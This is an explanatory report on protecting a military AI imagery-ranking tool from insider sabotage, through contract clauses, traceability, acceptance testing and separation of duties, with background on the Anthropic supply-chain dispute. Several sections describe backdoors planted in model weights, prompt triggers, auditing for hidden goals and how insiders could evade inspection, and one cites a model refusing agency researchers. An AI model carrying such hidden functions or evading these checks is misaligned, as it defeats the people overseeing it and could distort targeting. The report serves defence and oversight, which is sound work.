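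Michael repeated the Pentagon's view in a television interview on 20 November, saying that Anthropic's models were still "definitely supply chain risks". Freedom Bunker's *“Definitely” A Supply Chain Risk* (2026) reproduces part of the interview. As in his March memorandum, he complained about the company's terms of service. He said they forbid battlefield management and weapons development, but the two limits at issue in the California case were narrower. In the published extracts, he did not repeat the memorandum's warnings about tampering.

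### The separate case in Washington

Michael could say that a federal appeals court agreed with him because DoD had made two designations on the same day. The second was made under the broader Federal Acquisition Supply Chain Security Act (FASCSA), and a divided appeals court in Washington upheld it on 25 September.

That court asked only whether Hegseth's decision was reasonable, and resolved doubts about the law in the government's favour because national security was at stake. Steptoe reports that the court relied on Claude's refusal to answer researchers at one agency and on Anthropic's assertion that a possible military operation would breach its terms. The court accepted DoD's concern that people might die if a model refused to cooperate during a mission. One judge dissented, arguing that FASCSA requires the same malicious intent as section 3252.

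The California ruling gives a milder account of what appear to be the same two incidents. The agency was the Centers for Disease Control and Prevention, which was using the ordinary commercial version of Claude, and Anthropic worked with it to fix the problem. The operation came up when an unnamed Anthropic executive questioned a software vendor about its use of Claude. Anthropic's chief executive later confirmed to DoD that the company had no objection to that use. Neither incident involved anyone secretly changing a model.

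The courts also disagreed about procedure. Mondaq reports that the Washington majority thought DoD had shown that no milder alternative was available, and treated its failure to give Anthropic a prior hearing as harmless error. MeriTalk's *Former National Security Officials Warn Anthropic Ruling Threatens Federal AI Procurement* describes a filing in which 17 former officials object to this reasoning. They point out that Hegseth announced the decision four days before he formally made it, and argue that before making such a determination, DoD should identify a specific threat, assess its consequences, consider alternatives and write down its reasons.

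The ruling may not last. In *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*, Morse (2026) thinks the full court will probably grant Anthropic's request for a rehearing, because it has reversed panels that sided with the executive in three major cases since 2018.

Until then, the designation remains in effect. The National Law Review's *D.C. Circuit Upholds Anthropic FASCSA Designation and Endorses Broad Interpretation* advises contractors to treat it as an active requirement. Mondaq adds that they have no duty to remove Anthropic's products until a DoD contracting officer tells them to in writing.

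If the imagery contractor got such a letter about its model supplier, it would have to switch quickly to another company's model. DoD gave its own offices 180 days to remove Anthropic's products. The team would have to repeat the post-training, and every score would change at once, so old test results would no longer be a fair comparison. Das planted his code in the army payroll system during this kind of handover. An exclusion meant to protect the tool from its supplier could therefore give someone on the contractor's staff an unusually good chance to tamper with it. The programme office should treat a forced replacement as a new system and test it from scratch.

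### Suspicion of a company and evidence about a worker

Michael's memorandum gave four reasons why the risk had grown: Anthropic had insisted on its terms, asked for a say in operational decisions, criticised DoD in the press, and questioned how the military used its model. Apart from the usage limits themselves, Lin found no support for the claim about operational decisions. Even if all four claims were true, they would not show that anyone had altered anything.

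Bayes' rule makes the difference clearer. Let $H$ be the claim that someone at a supplier has planted a hidden function, and $E$ a new piece of evidence. Then

$$\frac{P(H \mid E)}{P(\text{not } H \mid E)} = \frac{P(E \mid H)}{P(E \mid \text{not } H)} \times \frac{P(H)}{P(\text{not } H)}.$$

The first fraction on the right is how likely the evidence is if there is a hidden function, divided by how likely it is if there isn't. Suppose the chance of a hidden function starts at one in 1,000. A public quarrel with the customer is about as likely at an honest company as at a dishonest one, and a saboteur has good reason to avoid attention, so the fraction is near one and the chance hardly changes. The government argued in court that hostility might turn into sabotage if Anthropic didn't get its way. If that makes a quarrel three times as likely when there is a hidden function as when there isn't,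 the chance rises to about 0.3%.

Now suppose an administrator finds that the weights on the analysts' computers differ from the approved file, and nobody can explain why. Say this would happen in half of all cases with a hidden function and, because of careless record-keeping, in one in 200 cases without one. The fraction is then 100, and the chance of a hidden function rises to about 9%. That is far from proof, but it is a good reason to stop the next update and find out who handled the file.

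The remedy under both Section 3252 and FASCSA is to exclude a source, which means a company. That does not help a programme office that has doubts about one of a company's 40 people and wants to keep the other 39 at work. Excluding the company would also leave the office with a new supplier whose employees it knows even less about. To investigate one worker, the office needs records of what that person changed and the right to see them, and it will have these only if the contract provides for them.

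### Clauses for the programme office

The first clause is a right to inspect the source code, the build settings, the data records and the weights. The data records should show who labelled each image, when, and what the label was before any change. The clause needs a time limit, such as five working days from request to access, because an insider with a month's warning can remove the evidence. It should also require the contractor to keep earlier versions and make them available, since an inspector with only the latest weights has nothing to compare them with. The right should continue after the contract ends, and two years would be reasonable, given that both Das and Lauffenburger set their code to act after their own jobs had ended.

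The California record contains a useful precedent for requiring notice of changes, because DoD decides when a new Anthropic model goes into service and the company cannot deploy one by itself. The imagery contract could say that no update takes effect until the programme office has received a list of changes, ten working days in advance, and accepted it. The list must include changes to labels, the system prompt and tool permissions, which engineers may think too small to mention. Urgent repairs need an exception, or analysts will be stuck with a broken tool. An insider could abuse the exception by calling a change urgent, so the contract should require a full review of every urgent change within a week and allow only a few each year.

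These duties must also bind subcontractors, an arrangement that contract lawyers call flow-down. Without it, the office could inspect the prime contractor but not the company that labelled the 60,000 images. Existing procurement rules offer only a model for this. Lin's order cites one that bars prime contractors from giving subcontracts above $45,000 to firms that the government has debarred, with an exception for off-the-shelf products. That rule keeps out companies with a known record, so it would not exclude the labelling firm. A flow-down clause should have no minimum contract value, because a $30,000 labelling job can affect the model as much as a $3 million one.

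Software that engineers use while building the tool is easy to overlook. According to *Developments in Anthropic Challenges to Department of War Supply Chain Risk "Designation"*, government lawyers told the California court that the section 3252 designation would not stop a contractor from using Claude under a general licence to write code for a national security system. DoD could forbid that separately. The same gap exists for every coding assistant, so the contract should require the contractor to list the ones its engineers use.

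The model supplier will be the hardest to bind. A firm of 40 people has little bargaining power over a company with hundreds of millions of dollars in government business, and the supplier may refuse its terms. DoD has much more bargaining power, and could negotiate inspection terms once for all the programmes that use a model. S. 5601 would also help, because it covers the large suppliers that a small contractor can't bind. The bill leaves out small contractors, but a contract can bind them.

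The contract should require independent testing in a separate clause, with its own budget. The tester needs access to the weights and some training data, and must be able to choose test images that the contractor has never seen. The Foundation for American Innovation's *Secret Loyalties in Government AI* cites an experiment in which auditors looked for a goal that researchers had planted in a model. Those with access to the weights and training data found it, while a team that could only question the model failed. If the contract says only that an outside firm may "evaluate" the tool, the contractor can comply by giving the firm a login without access to the weights or training data.

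The office should also ask for its own incident notice. The deadline can be 72 hours, as in S. 5601, but the period should start when there is a reasonable suspicion. Employees need a way to report directly to the office, with whatever whistleblower protection the law gives them. The office must also be able to refuse an update and withhold payment if the contractor blocks an inspection. Otherwise, a contractor that is late with a delivery will save money by breaking the clause.

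### How intellectual property terms block inspection

A contractor can accept all of this and still have a lawful reason to keep inspectors out. Under US defence rules, the government's rights in software depend largely on who paid to develop it, and commercial products usually come with the seller's standard licence. For the imagery tool, the government paid for the code that sorts the images, while the supplier paid for the model and licenses it to the prime contractor.

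The simplest obstacle is that the office may never have received the source code. If the contract orders a working program without requiring source code, the office may have extensive rights in the code but have to pay for a copy later. Suppliers' licences also often forbid customers to take a product apart or show it to outsiders, and a tester who examines the weights may be doing both. The prime contractor can't waive the ban, because it can't grant rights it doesn't have. The training data may also be unavailable if the supplier treats its choice of data as a trade secret.

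The armed forces have a similar dispute with manufacturers over repairs, because mechanics often can't fix a machine without the maker's technical information. Both chambers' versions of the defence act for fiscal year 2027 contain "right to repair" provisions, but the chair of the House Armed Services Committee doubts that major reforms will survive in the final text, according to Defense Daily's *HASC Chair Rogers Casts Doubt On ‘Right To Repair’ Reform*. If Congress won't make manufacturers share repair information for vehicles the forces own, a programme office shouldn't expect it to require access to a model that the contractor only licenses.

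The supplier's worry is partly justified, because weights are expensive to produce and easy to copy, and somebody could steal or alter each extra copy. Inspection on the supplier's premises deals with most of this. Named inspectors sign a confidentiality agreement, work on the supplier's machines and take away their findings but no files. Because the supplier chooses which file to show them, the inspectors must confirm that it is the same one the analysts are using. Another option is escrow, where a neutral company holds a sealed copy and opens it only under agreed conditions, such as after an incident or if the supplier goes bankrupt.

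An insider can use these rules to avoid inspection without breaking any of them. If the division head at the imagery contractor wanted to hide something, he or she could say that the licence doesn't allow inspection, which would be plausible because it is often true. The office should therefore ask bidders for the licence terms before it awards the contract, while it can still choose a supplier that permits inspection.

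### Who is independent enough to test

The contractor's testers know the tool best, but their employer loses money when a release is late. A testing firm hired by the contractor is a little better, although it will want to be hired again. The programme office has a stronger interest in finding a backdoor that hides a missile launcher, but its staff have promised their superiors a working tool by a certain date and may not look hard for reasons to delay it.

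The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank, raises a larger objection about models that are secretly loyal to someone in the executive branch. It says that every institution now able to evaluate the most advanced models belongs to that branch, so the evaluators would be looking for a fault that benefits their own superiors. It agrees that the government has every reason to look for loyalty to a foreign power or to an AI company.

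The think tank adds that the executive has great leverage over AI companies. The executive buys their products, decides on export licences for the chips they need, enforces competition law, and controls the security approvals that allow sales to the government. The think tank argues that this leverage can work without an official's order, because companies that depend on a regulator learn to guess what it wants. Evaluation makes guessing easier, because a company can see which answers pass. The think tank proposes that Congress set up an evaluator of its own, either in the Government Accountability Office, which answers to Congress, or in a new body. In the meantime, it wants independent researchers to start testing the commercial models that congressional staff already use.

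The Anthropic dispute supports the point about leverage. DoD ordered the company's products removed from its systems within six months, and Hegseth had also threatened to use the Defense Production Act to force the company to supply them. But Anthropic refused to give in, and the dispute left a record in emails and court filings. If a company quietly gave in, as the think tank fears, it would leave much less evidence.

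The think tank's claim about existing evaluators is slightly too broad. The California court found that outside cloud companies also test each new Claude model before DoD uses it, though these companies are only partly independent because they sell to the same government. The interim proposal has a more serious problem. Outside researchers testing commercial products can usually only query the model, and the auditors who failed in the think tank's own experiment worked the same way. Such tests might set a useful precedent, but a clean result would be weak evidence that a model has no hidden functions.

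Congress is not neutral either. When the president's party controls it, its leaders may be as reluctant as the executive to find an embarrassing loyalty in a model. Congress will have a stronger incentive to look from January 2027, when Democrats take both chambers under a Republican president, but that incentive could weaken again after a later election. An evaluator with a fixed budget and a director whom neither side can easily dismiss would be less affected by these changes. It would still need security clearances, skilled staff and access to model weights that suppliers are reluctant to show anyone.

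An official who approved a strike might not want analysts to study pictures of the damage, and a friendly executive at the contractor could have the imagery tool rank those pictures low. The programme office reports to that official's department. If the office alone picks the tester and reads the results, the official may be able to suppress them. The contract can make this harder by requiring that a DoD laboratory outside the official's chain of command choose the tester, that the tester receive the same fee whatever it finds, and that the full report go to DoD's inspector general on the day the office receives it.

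## Writing down the approved functions and testing against them

Even a tester whom nobody can pressure needs a precise description of the imagery tool's approved functions to test it against. If the programme office has written only that the tool "helps analysts prioritise imagery", almost any behaviour fits. For example, the tester might find a rule in the code that takes 40 points off every picture from one valley, and an engineer might explain that the valley is usually cloudy and its pictures are poor. That may be true, and the rule would fit the description because it is a way of prioritising imagery. If the office had written that a score may depend only on what a picture shows, and never on where the drone took it, the rule would be a breach whatever the engineer's reason.

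The office's three original functions (rank the images, explain each ranking, send nothing outside the military network) are too general to test against. A usable list breaks them down into things that someone can check on a running computer.

| Subject | Approved for the imagery tool |
|---|---|
| Inputs | Drone pictures in two file formats, without location data; the accepted system prompt |
| Outputs | For each picture, one score from 0 to 100 and one sentence |
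| Data stores | Reads the image archive; writes to the score table and the activity log |
| Network connections | The archive server and the score server, both at the analysts' base |
| Tools for the model | Read a picture; write a score |
| Permitted users | Analysts on the current roster; two administrators, by name |
| Forbidden actions | Deleting, moving or altering a picture; leaving one unscored; changing its own settings or weights |
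| Who may approve a change | One official in the programme office, by name, and one deputy |

Withholding location data from the tool removes the easiest way to single out a compound, although a model might still recognise the terrain. Because the tool is banned from changing its own weights, it can't learn from analysts' ratings until the office agrees.

The contractor's engineers will probably write the first draft, because they know the tool best. An insider among them could slip in an entry that a hidden function needs, such as a "maintenance connection". The office should therefore ask the analysts or the base's own staff, not the engineers, why each entry is necessary, and strike out any that nobody can justify. The list should be detailed about how the tool interacts with anything outside itself, but it should not include every temporary file. If each update produces 80 trivial differences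 from the list, people will soon approve them all without looking.

### Tracing in both directions

Engineers can check code against such a list through two-way traceability, which links every requirement to a test and to the code that implements it, and every piece of code back to a requirement. The best-known strict version is in DO-178C, a standard for aircraft software. *AC 20-115D* (2017), guidance from the US Federal Aviation Administration, tells applicants to satisfy every objective that the standard sets for their software's level, which depends on how much harm a failure could do. The imagery tool runs on the ground, so its makers don't have to follow DO-178C, but they can use the same method.

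George Romanski, a certification specialist, explains the forward direction in Electronic Design's *George Romanski of Verocel Explains DO-178C Certification for Airborne Equipment*. Engineers refine each broad requirement until a programmer can write code directly from it. For the imagery tool, "score every picture" might become "if the model returns no score within ten seconds, put the picture at the top of the list and flag it". A programmer writes 15 lines of code to do that, and a tester feeds in a damaged file to see where it appears in the list.

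Tracing forwards, from requirements to code, reveals only what is missing. An engineer could meet every requirement, pass every test and still add 30 lines for a private purpose. *DO-178 & DO-254 Traceability*, by AFuzion, a company that sells training in the standard, notes that simple forward tracing cannot isolate extraneous parts such as unused code. DO-178C therefore also requires tracing backwards, from code to requirements.

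Tests help to find the extra lines. LDRA's *DO-178C Technical Briefing*, from a maker of testing tools, pairs two-way tracing with structural coverage analysis, which measures how much of the source code the tests have run. Say the imagery tool has 12,000 lines, and the tests based on its requirements run 11,700 of them. The team must then explain the other 300. It finds that 180 deal with rare errors that nobody had tested, and writes the tests. Another 90 are left over from an old file format, so the team deletes them. The last 30 act only on pictures from one area, and no requirement mentions areas. A reviewer reading all 12,000 lines could easily have missed those 30, but coverage analysis left only 300 to examine.

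High test coverage does not prove that code is free of hidden functions, because a line can run in every test and still do something outside the requirements. Until a second person has read both the line and the requirement it is linked to, the only evidence for that link is the programmer's claim.

Developers sometimes leave extra code in on purpose but switch it off, usually because they reused a component and this customer doesn't need all of it. Johnson's *Software Development* reproduces the rule for such code from DO-178B, the standard's predecessor, which requires the design to describe how the developers ensure that nobody can enable it on the target computer.

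Military software is likely to contain more of this dormant code. According to MeriTalk's *Pentagon CIO Sets Rules for AI-Assisted Software Development*, a DoD instruction in effect since 8 September 2026 directs the department to prefer existing software, open-source components and commercial products to new development. If the imagery tool takes its display from another project, it may inherit a button that emails pictures. An insider could then turn on the email function by changing one setting, and the function's change history would show nothing suspicious. The contractor should delete the function where possible. Otherwise, the office should list it as present but disabled, and the tester should try to switch it on.

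The same instruction treats AI-generated code as unverified input and requires teams to record which models, versions and significant datasets they used to generate or test software. An AI assistant asked for 15 lines of code may well return 60. The record shows which model produced the code, but a person still has to identify which requirement the 45 extra lines serve.

### Where tracing fails for a trained model

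The method fails inside the model because all of the weights together carry out every requirement. An engineer cannot trace the requirement that military vehicles rank high to a particular part of the model, or trace a single weight back to a particular requirement.

Measuring coverage, or how much of the system the tests use, also fails to reveal backdoors in most image models. In ordinary code, it can reveal an unwanted instruction that never runs during testing. A typical image model uses nearly every weight for every picture, though some large models use different parts for different inputs. One test picture therefore gives close to full coverage, including the weights behind a backdoor.

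The contractor can still trace the training data. Each batch of labelled pictures should have a recorded reason. For example, the team might record that it added 4,000 dusk pictures because the tool must work at dusk. A batch of 300 relabelled pictures that nobody asked for would then stand out, much as the 30 lines of code did. Tracing finds unexplained data but can miss unexplained behaviour, because a batch with a good recorded reason may still contain false labels.

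The office can also replace vague requirements with figures. If a model is only required to rank pictures, one that ranks a particular compound low arguably still complies. The office could instead require that at least 95% of pictures showing a missile launcher reach the top 500, in every district and at every time of day. A model that did well overall but failed in one district would then break a written rule. Testers can check this only on the pictures they have, and working out how much a clean result proves is a separate statistical problem.

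Ordinary code around the model can enforce limits regardless of what the model has learned. If the program accepts only a number and a sentence from the model, and the model has no route to the network, a backdoor in the weights can't email anything. The backdoor can still make the model rank a picture wrongly and give a misleading reason. The written list therefore limits what the model can reach much more reliably than it limits how the model scores pictures.

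### The acceptance test

Tracing relies on the contractor's code and records, but the program installed for the analysts may not match that code. Before the office takes delivery, the tool must pass a system acceptance test that compares the installed program with the approved list.

The tester installs the delivered version on an isolated copy of the base's network, without help from the contractor. The tester first checks in the operating system, rather than the manual, which accounts exist and what each may read, write or run. For the next week, the tester records every connection that the tool opens or tries to open, including failed attempts, because a connection that the test network blocks might succeed at the base. To catch delayed code like Das's, the tester also moves the computer's clock past the end of the contract and watches again.

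Then the tester feeds in 5,000 pictures. The system should produce exactly 5,000 scores and 5,000 sentences, and the archive should be unchanged. Finally, the tester logs in as an ordinary analyst and tries each forbidden action.

Write $A$ for the set of approved permissions, connections and outputs, and $O$ for the set that the tester observed. The test produces two lists of differences:

$$O \setminus A \ \ \text{(present but not approved)}, \qquad A \setminus O \ \ \text{(approved but absent)}.$$

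A missing function can be just as serious as an unapproved one if it is a safeguard, though people naturally look for the unapproved ones. If the tool should write an activity log and doesn't, nobody will be able to find out later who changed a setting.

The set $O$ contains only the connections and outputs that occurred during the test, so it may omit a connection that needs a trigger. Permissions are easier to check, because an account's right to write to a server is visible whether or not anyone has used it. Unapproved permissions therefore deserve as much attention as unapproved connections and outputs.

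*Army to launch Project Gatekeeper* (Lawrence, 2026) describes a US Army plan to vet suppliers' code with AI in an isolated environment, so that their software can join the Army's network sooner. AI could probably compare a product's permissions with an approved list faster than a person can, but somebody would have to supply that list for each product.

A failed test also needs a consequence. Under U.S. Army (2025) guidance on financial systems, written partly with insiders in mind, a system that fails an inspection is denied authorisation to operate. The chief information officer lifts the denial once the responsible officials present a detailed plan for complying. A plan may be enough for a missing password rule, but not for an unexplained function, because the analysts would be using the tool with the function still in it.

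### A nightly message

Suppose the test of the June update finds one unapproved connection. At two o'clock each night, the tool sends a short message to a third server, which is also inside the military network. The office can approve the connection, remove it or investigate it. The office is tempted to approve it, because nothing leaves the network and the analysts are waiting.

The office holds back the update, leaves the May version running and copies everything the contractor delivered before anyone questions the team. The change records show that an engineer added the connection in April with the note "health check". The base's maintenance staff confirm that the server is theirs and that they asked for a nightly message with the tool's version and free disk space. So far, this is an openly requested function that nobody put on the approved list. The office could approve it by adding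 the server and the message's two items to the list.

Then the tester reads the message and finds a third item, the file names of the 50 lowest-ranked pictures. The maintenance staff never asked for them. The engineer says the names helped him fix a fault in the scores and he forgot to take them out. That is plausible, but someone who wanted to make sure certain pictures stayed at the bottom might say the same.

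Removing the file names would fix the message but wouldn't show whether the same person had also changed the ranking. Approving them would be worse, because the office might be approving a hidden function. The office instead rejects the update and has someone from outside the team investigate the 50 pictures and the engineer's other changes.

If the pictures show empty fields and cloud, and an old message shows that the engineer told colleagues what he was doing, the office has the file names removed, approves the health check and closes the case. If 20 of the pictures show the same compound, the office treats the case as a suspected hidden function. The office has spent perhaps three days on this, which is manageable if the list is good enough to keep such discrepancies rare.

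### The Army's memo on NGC2

In September 2025 a US Army official described a much larger system on which this kind of comparison would have been impossible. The system, Next Generation Command and Control (NGC2), links soldiers, sensors, vehicles and commanders. Anduril, which makes drones and military software, was building the prototype under a $100 million contract, with Palantir, Microsoft and several smaller firms as partners.

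Gabriele Chiulli, the Army technology official responsible for authorising the prototype, wrote in an internal memo of 5 September that the Army should treat it as "very high risk". *Anduril and Palantir battlefield communication system 'very high risk'* (Stone, 2025) reports the memo's warning that the Army could not control who saw what, see what users were doing or verify that the software was secure. Any authorised user could open every application and all the data, whatever their clearance, and the system did not log what they did. *Army says it's mitigated 'critical' cybersecurity deficiencies in early NGC2 prototype*, by Pomerleau, quotes a passage that lists insider threats among the dangers and describes a "rush to get capabilities into the system" without real oversight.

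The platform also ran other companies' applications that the Army had never assessed for security. One had 25 high-severity flaws in its code. Three others each had over 200 possible flaws that still needed assessment, so some may have been false alarms.

Anduril replied that the memo was "an outdated snapshot" and that it had already dealt with the concerns in the normal course of development. Palantir said no vulnerabilities had turned up in its own platform. *Army Discovers, Immediately Resolves NGC2 Cybersecurity Risks* (Collins, 2025) reports that Leonel Garciga, the Army's chief information officer and Chiulli's supervisor, said the Army had quickly helped the programme office and the vendor sort through the flaws and "put mitigations in place". About four weeks after the memo, Garciga told Stone he thought only one application still had vulnerabilities. dev.ua's *US Army finds critical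 cyber threats in Anduril and Palantir's NGC2* adds that a planned exercise went ahead on 15 September, ten days after Chiulli signed the memo.

Garciga's and Palantir's replies are about vulnerabilities, meaning mistakes that an attacker could exploit. Chiulli was also worried about what the Army could not see. A code scanner looks for known kinds of mistake, and a rule that lowers the score of one compound needn't contain any, because it can work as its author intended. An application on the prototype could have contained such a rule and passed every scan, and without logs or limits on access the Army would have had little chance of noticing. None of the reports suggests that this happened.

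By August 2026 the Army had a better answer for NGC2, which then combined more than 40 applications from over 60 vendors. Officials told reporters that each application undergoes code scans, risk assessments and technical reviews before it enters use (Axios, *How the Army is securing its AI battlefield future*, 2026). In a recent test, monitoring tools detected unusual behaviour in one application and automatically isolated it while investigators checked whether someone had compromised it. This is the Army's own account, from a media visit to an exercise, but it suggests that the Army had some definition of normal behaviour to compare against.

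The pressure to hurry remains. DVIDS's *Army leaders*, a military news release from July, quotes the secretary of the Army as saying that the biggest risk is "not moving fast enough". In October the Army gave Anduril a contract worth up to $1.8 billion over five years to extend NGC2 to more units (Lawrence, 2026, *Army awards Anduril contract worth up to $1.8B over five years*).

### When a change needs fresh approval

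Garciga also told Stone that the Army might soon give the Palantir cloud service beneath NGC2 a "continuous authority to operate", which would let it deploy updates more quickly. Under such a standing permission, officials mainly approve the process that produces updates and spend less time on each one. This suits security fixes, which are most useful when they arrive early. But an insider works inside the approved process, so the imagery contract should limit any standing permission to code updates that leave every entry on the approved list unchanged. For these updates, an automatic comparison of permissions, connections and outputs is enough to start with.

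New weights need the whole acceptance test again, however little retraining the team did, because training can shift every weight and no part of the model can be assumed unchanged. An update that would alter the list, for instance by giving the model a third tool, needs the official's approval before the contractor builds it, because people tend to find reasons to keep a finished feature once it has arrived.

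A DoD memo, which Executive Gov's *Hegseth's Memo Targets Barriers to Counter-UAS Employment* dates to 28 September 2026, limits repeat safety reviews of weapons that shoot down drones. According to the department's announcement, reproduced in The St. Kitts Nevis Observer's *Department of War Accelerates Counter-UAS Employment to Defend American Airspace Sovereignty*, one review is enough while the weapon, its configuration and its use stay the same. The services may repeat it only if a "material change" has introduced a risk that the first review did not cover. Hegseth has since issued a new version of the memo, according to Vincent (2026), in *Hegseth issues 'corrected copy' of recently unveiled counter-drone guidance*, so anyone relying on the rule should check which version they have.

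The rule doesn't cover the imagery tool, but the office could adopt it anyway. "Configuration" is the most useful word in the rule, because a worker can widen a permission without changing the system or its use. "Material" is the weak point, because if the contractor decides what is material, an insider can call a change minor. The office should decide instead, using its own tester's comparison of the old and new versions.

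The counter-drone memo also makes approval easier than refusal. Officials must treat delay as a risk and sign an explanation if they refuse. That is reasonable when drones are attacking a base, and a late update can also seriously harm analysts' work. The memo allows time-limited approvals where tests indicate low or manageable risk, which would suit the imagery tool. A display change could go into use for 30 days while the tester finishes, and the approval would lapse if nobody renewed it.

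A new use may need approval even though no file has changed. Another unit might use the tool on pictures of ships, which nobody has tested it on, or another program might start reading its scores. NDTV's *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets* reports that DoD is building a network of AI agents to support battle management and targeting. It also reports that targeting doctrine revised in April describes future AI that initiates actions while humans monitor it. If one of those agents drafted strike options from the ten highest-ranked pictures, a hidden function in the imagery tool could influence what a commander attacks. The entry for permitted users should therefore cover programs as well as people.

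At that point somebody should also ask whether the tool has become part of a weapon. According to the Department of Defense (DoD), its Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, requires senior officials to conduct an extra review before an autonomous weapon is developed and deployed, unless the weapon meets a specific exemption. Human Rights Watch (2023) objects that certain officials can waive the review for urgent military need, and cites a DoD spokesperson who reportedly said in 2019 that no weapon had yet been required to undergo it.

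A tool that ranks pictures for analysts is almost certainly outside the directive. Its status is less clear if its scores guide a weapon, partly because, as *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul* (Tan, 2026) observes, nobody can agree on what "autonomous weapons" means. The directive is also due to change, because a presidential memorandum of June 2026 gave DoD 90 days to update its policy on autonomy in weapons, according to Formosa Deportiva's *El Pentágono ve un papel más amplio para la IA*. *Trump Issues AI National Security Directive* (Edwards, 2026) lists protection from unauthorised interference among the memorandum's aims.

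People's access also needs renewal. The U.S. Army's *Army System Authorization and Access Request Policy* (2025) requires contractors' staff to get a new authorisation when the Army extends their contract or awards a new one. It doesn't require one when a user requests privileged access, such as administrator rights, unless something else has changed, for example a loss of clearance. But an administrator of the imagery tool can replace the model, so adding a third name to the two on the list should need approval from the same official who approves new network connections.

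## Limiting what one worker can change alone

The approved list limits who may use the imagery tool at the analysts' base, but not what the contractor's 40 people can do to an update before it gets there. If one of them can edit the labels, start the training, replace the weights and sign the release, the acceptance test is almost the only check that could stop an unauthorised change from reaching the analysts. Companies reduce this power with least privilege, separation of duties and two-person approval, none of which is specific to AI.

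US agencies and their contractors usually take the exact wording of such rules from SP 800-53, a catalogue of security controls from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST). Each control has a code that a programme office can copy into a contract.

Least privilege (AC-6) means that an account can do only what its owner's job requires. The control's text, reproduced in STIG Viewer's *NIST 800-53 Rev 5*, also covers "processes acting on behalf of users", such as an AI agent. A labeller on the imagery tool needs to write labels but not to open the source code. Least privilege doesn't prevent that labeller from marking a missile launcher as unimportant, because the job requires writing labels.

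Separation of duties (AC-5) divides a task so that no one person can complete it alone. According to STIG Viewer, this includes keeping the people who administer access away from the audit records. P-SSCRM's *G.3.2 Separation of duties*, part of a guide to supply chain controls, applies the idea to hired programmers, whom a company can bar from moving code they wrote into the live system.

Under two-person approval, which NIST calls dual authorisation, the system blocks a change until a second authorised person accepts it. Two myctrl.tools pages describe the control. *AC-3(2) Dual Authorization* covers powerful commands, and *CM-5(4) Dual Authorization* covers changes to a system, where both people must have the skill to judge the change. A written policy asking engineers to get a second opinion is not two-person approval, because an engineer in a hurry can ignore it.

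The skill requirement is easy to neglect when one person has the expertise and another has the clearance. Microsoft told ProPublica that its global workers have no direct access to customers' systems, and that escorts with clearances and training provide direct support. This arrangement protects the customer only if the escort understands the commands well enough to refuse a bad one.

Some of these limits are already compulsory for many contractors. Truyo's *AC.L2-3.1.4* lists separation of duties as a CMMC Level 2 practice, and the newer text in CSF Tools' *03.01.04* requires a company to identify which duties it needs to separate. The Art of Service's *NIST SP 800-172 3.1.1e* reproduces a further requirement for dual authorisation of critical or sensitive operations that affect regulated data. A contractor could meet all these requirements on its file server and still let one engineer retrain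 the model alone, so the contract should name the parts of the tool that the rules cover.

### From the code repository to the deployment keys

**Code repository.** The repository holds the source code and its history. Engineers can propose changes to the parts they work on, but the repository accepts a change into the release version only after another authorised engineer approves it. The approval must lapse if the author edits anything afterwards. Otherwise the author could get harmless code approved and then add a hidden function.

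**Build system.** The build settings should be kept in the repository under the same rule. A server should then build each release automatically from the approved version, and engineers should not be able to log in and swap a file during the build. The administrators who maintain that server need a separate account for that work. Control AC-6(2), whose current wording appears in FedRAMP's *Access Control*, requires people with access to security functions to use an ordinary account for everything else.

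**Training data.** The labelling subcontractor should deliver each batch to a holding area, and the batch should enter the training set only after a second person accepts it. Banerjee and Aarne recommend storing datasets where nobody can overwrite them, and requiring multi-party authorisation for changes to the datasets and to the filters that remove bad data. The filters need this protection because an insider could weaken one instead of altering the data directly.

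**Training runs.** Whoever starts a run chooses the data, the starting weights and settings such as the size of each training step. Those choices should be in a file that a second person has approved, and the run should be able to read only what that file lists. Under the principle of least privilege, each worker's account should also control only that worker's jobs. Tian, the ByteDance intern, admits stopping another intern's jobs, which he could not have done from such an account.

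Only the training system should be able to save a finished set of model weights, and nobody should be able to replace a saved set. Testers need to read the weights, so they get read-only access. With these limits, an engineer who copies the weights and trains an altered version elsewhere cannot replace the original with it.

Engineers like to adjust the system prompt quickly because it is only text, but one added sentence can change how the model scores every image. Banerjee and Aarne point out that someone could also swap in a prompt containing the trigger for a backdoor already in the weights. The prompt should therefore be in the repository with the code, and the administrators at the base should not be able to edit it there.

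**Deployment keys.** A deployment key is a secret number that the contractor uses to sign each update, and the computers at the base reject any update without a valid signature. Anyone who has a copy of the key can sign an update that has skipped every earlier step. NIST's *Security and Privacy Controls for Information Systems and Organizations* gives cryptographic keys as an example of information to restrict. The contractor should keep the key in a hardware device that signs updates without revealing the key and works only when two people unlock it together. The programme office should hold a second key, and the base should require both signatures. The computers then enforce the contract clause that no update takes effect without the office's acceptance.

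### Counting who can do it all

All the numbers in this example are invented. After a year of deadlines, the imagery team's permissions have grown to look like this.

| Role | People | Edit | Approve | Build or train | Sign | Install at the base | Can do every step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team lead | 1 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 1 |
| Senior engineers | 6 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 6 |
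| Junior engineers | 14 | Yes | No | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Data and training staff | 8 | Yes | Yes | Yes | No | No | 0 |
| Testers | 5 | No | No | Yes | No | Yes | 0 |
| Administrators | 3 | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | 3 |
| Managers and support staff | 3 | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| **Total** | **40** | | | | | | **10** |

Each of ten people can take a change from the first edit to the analysts' computers without anyone's help. The contractor may sincerely believe that every change has been approved, because the records show an approval, but in some cases the person who wrote the change also approved it.

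Suppose the contractor now sets the repository to block people from approving their own changes. The team lead and the six senior engineers can then no longer change the code alone. The three administrators still can, because they run the approval tool and can switch the new rule off.

The company moves control of the approval tool to its security office, whose staff cannot edit the product. It lets administrators work on the build server only in pairs and requires two people for each signature. The base closes the remote maintenance account that the contractor's staff had used to install urgent repairs, so only the base's administrators can install anything.

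| Role | People | Edit | Approve | Build or train | Sign | Install at the base | Can do every step alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Team lead | 1 | No | Yes | No | With a second person | No | 0 |
| Senior engineers | 6 | Yes | Others' changes | No | No | No | 0 |
| Junior engineers | 14 | Yes | No | No | No | No | 0 |
| Data and training staff | 8 | Yes | No | Approved runs only | No | No | 0 |
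| Testers | 5 | No | No | No | With a second person | No | 0 |
| Administrators | 3 | No | No | With a second person | No | No | 0 |
| Managers and support staff | 3 | No | No | No | No | No | 0 |
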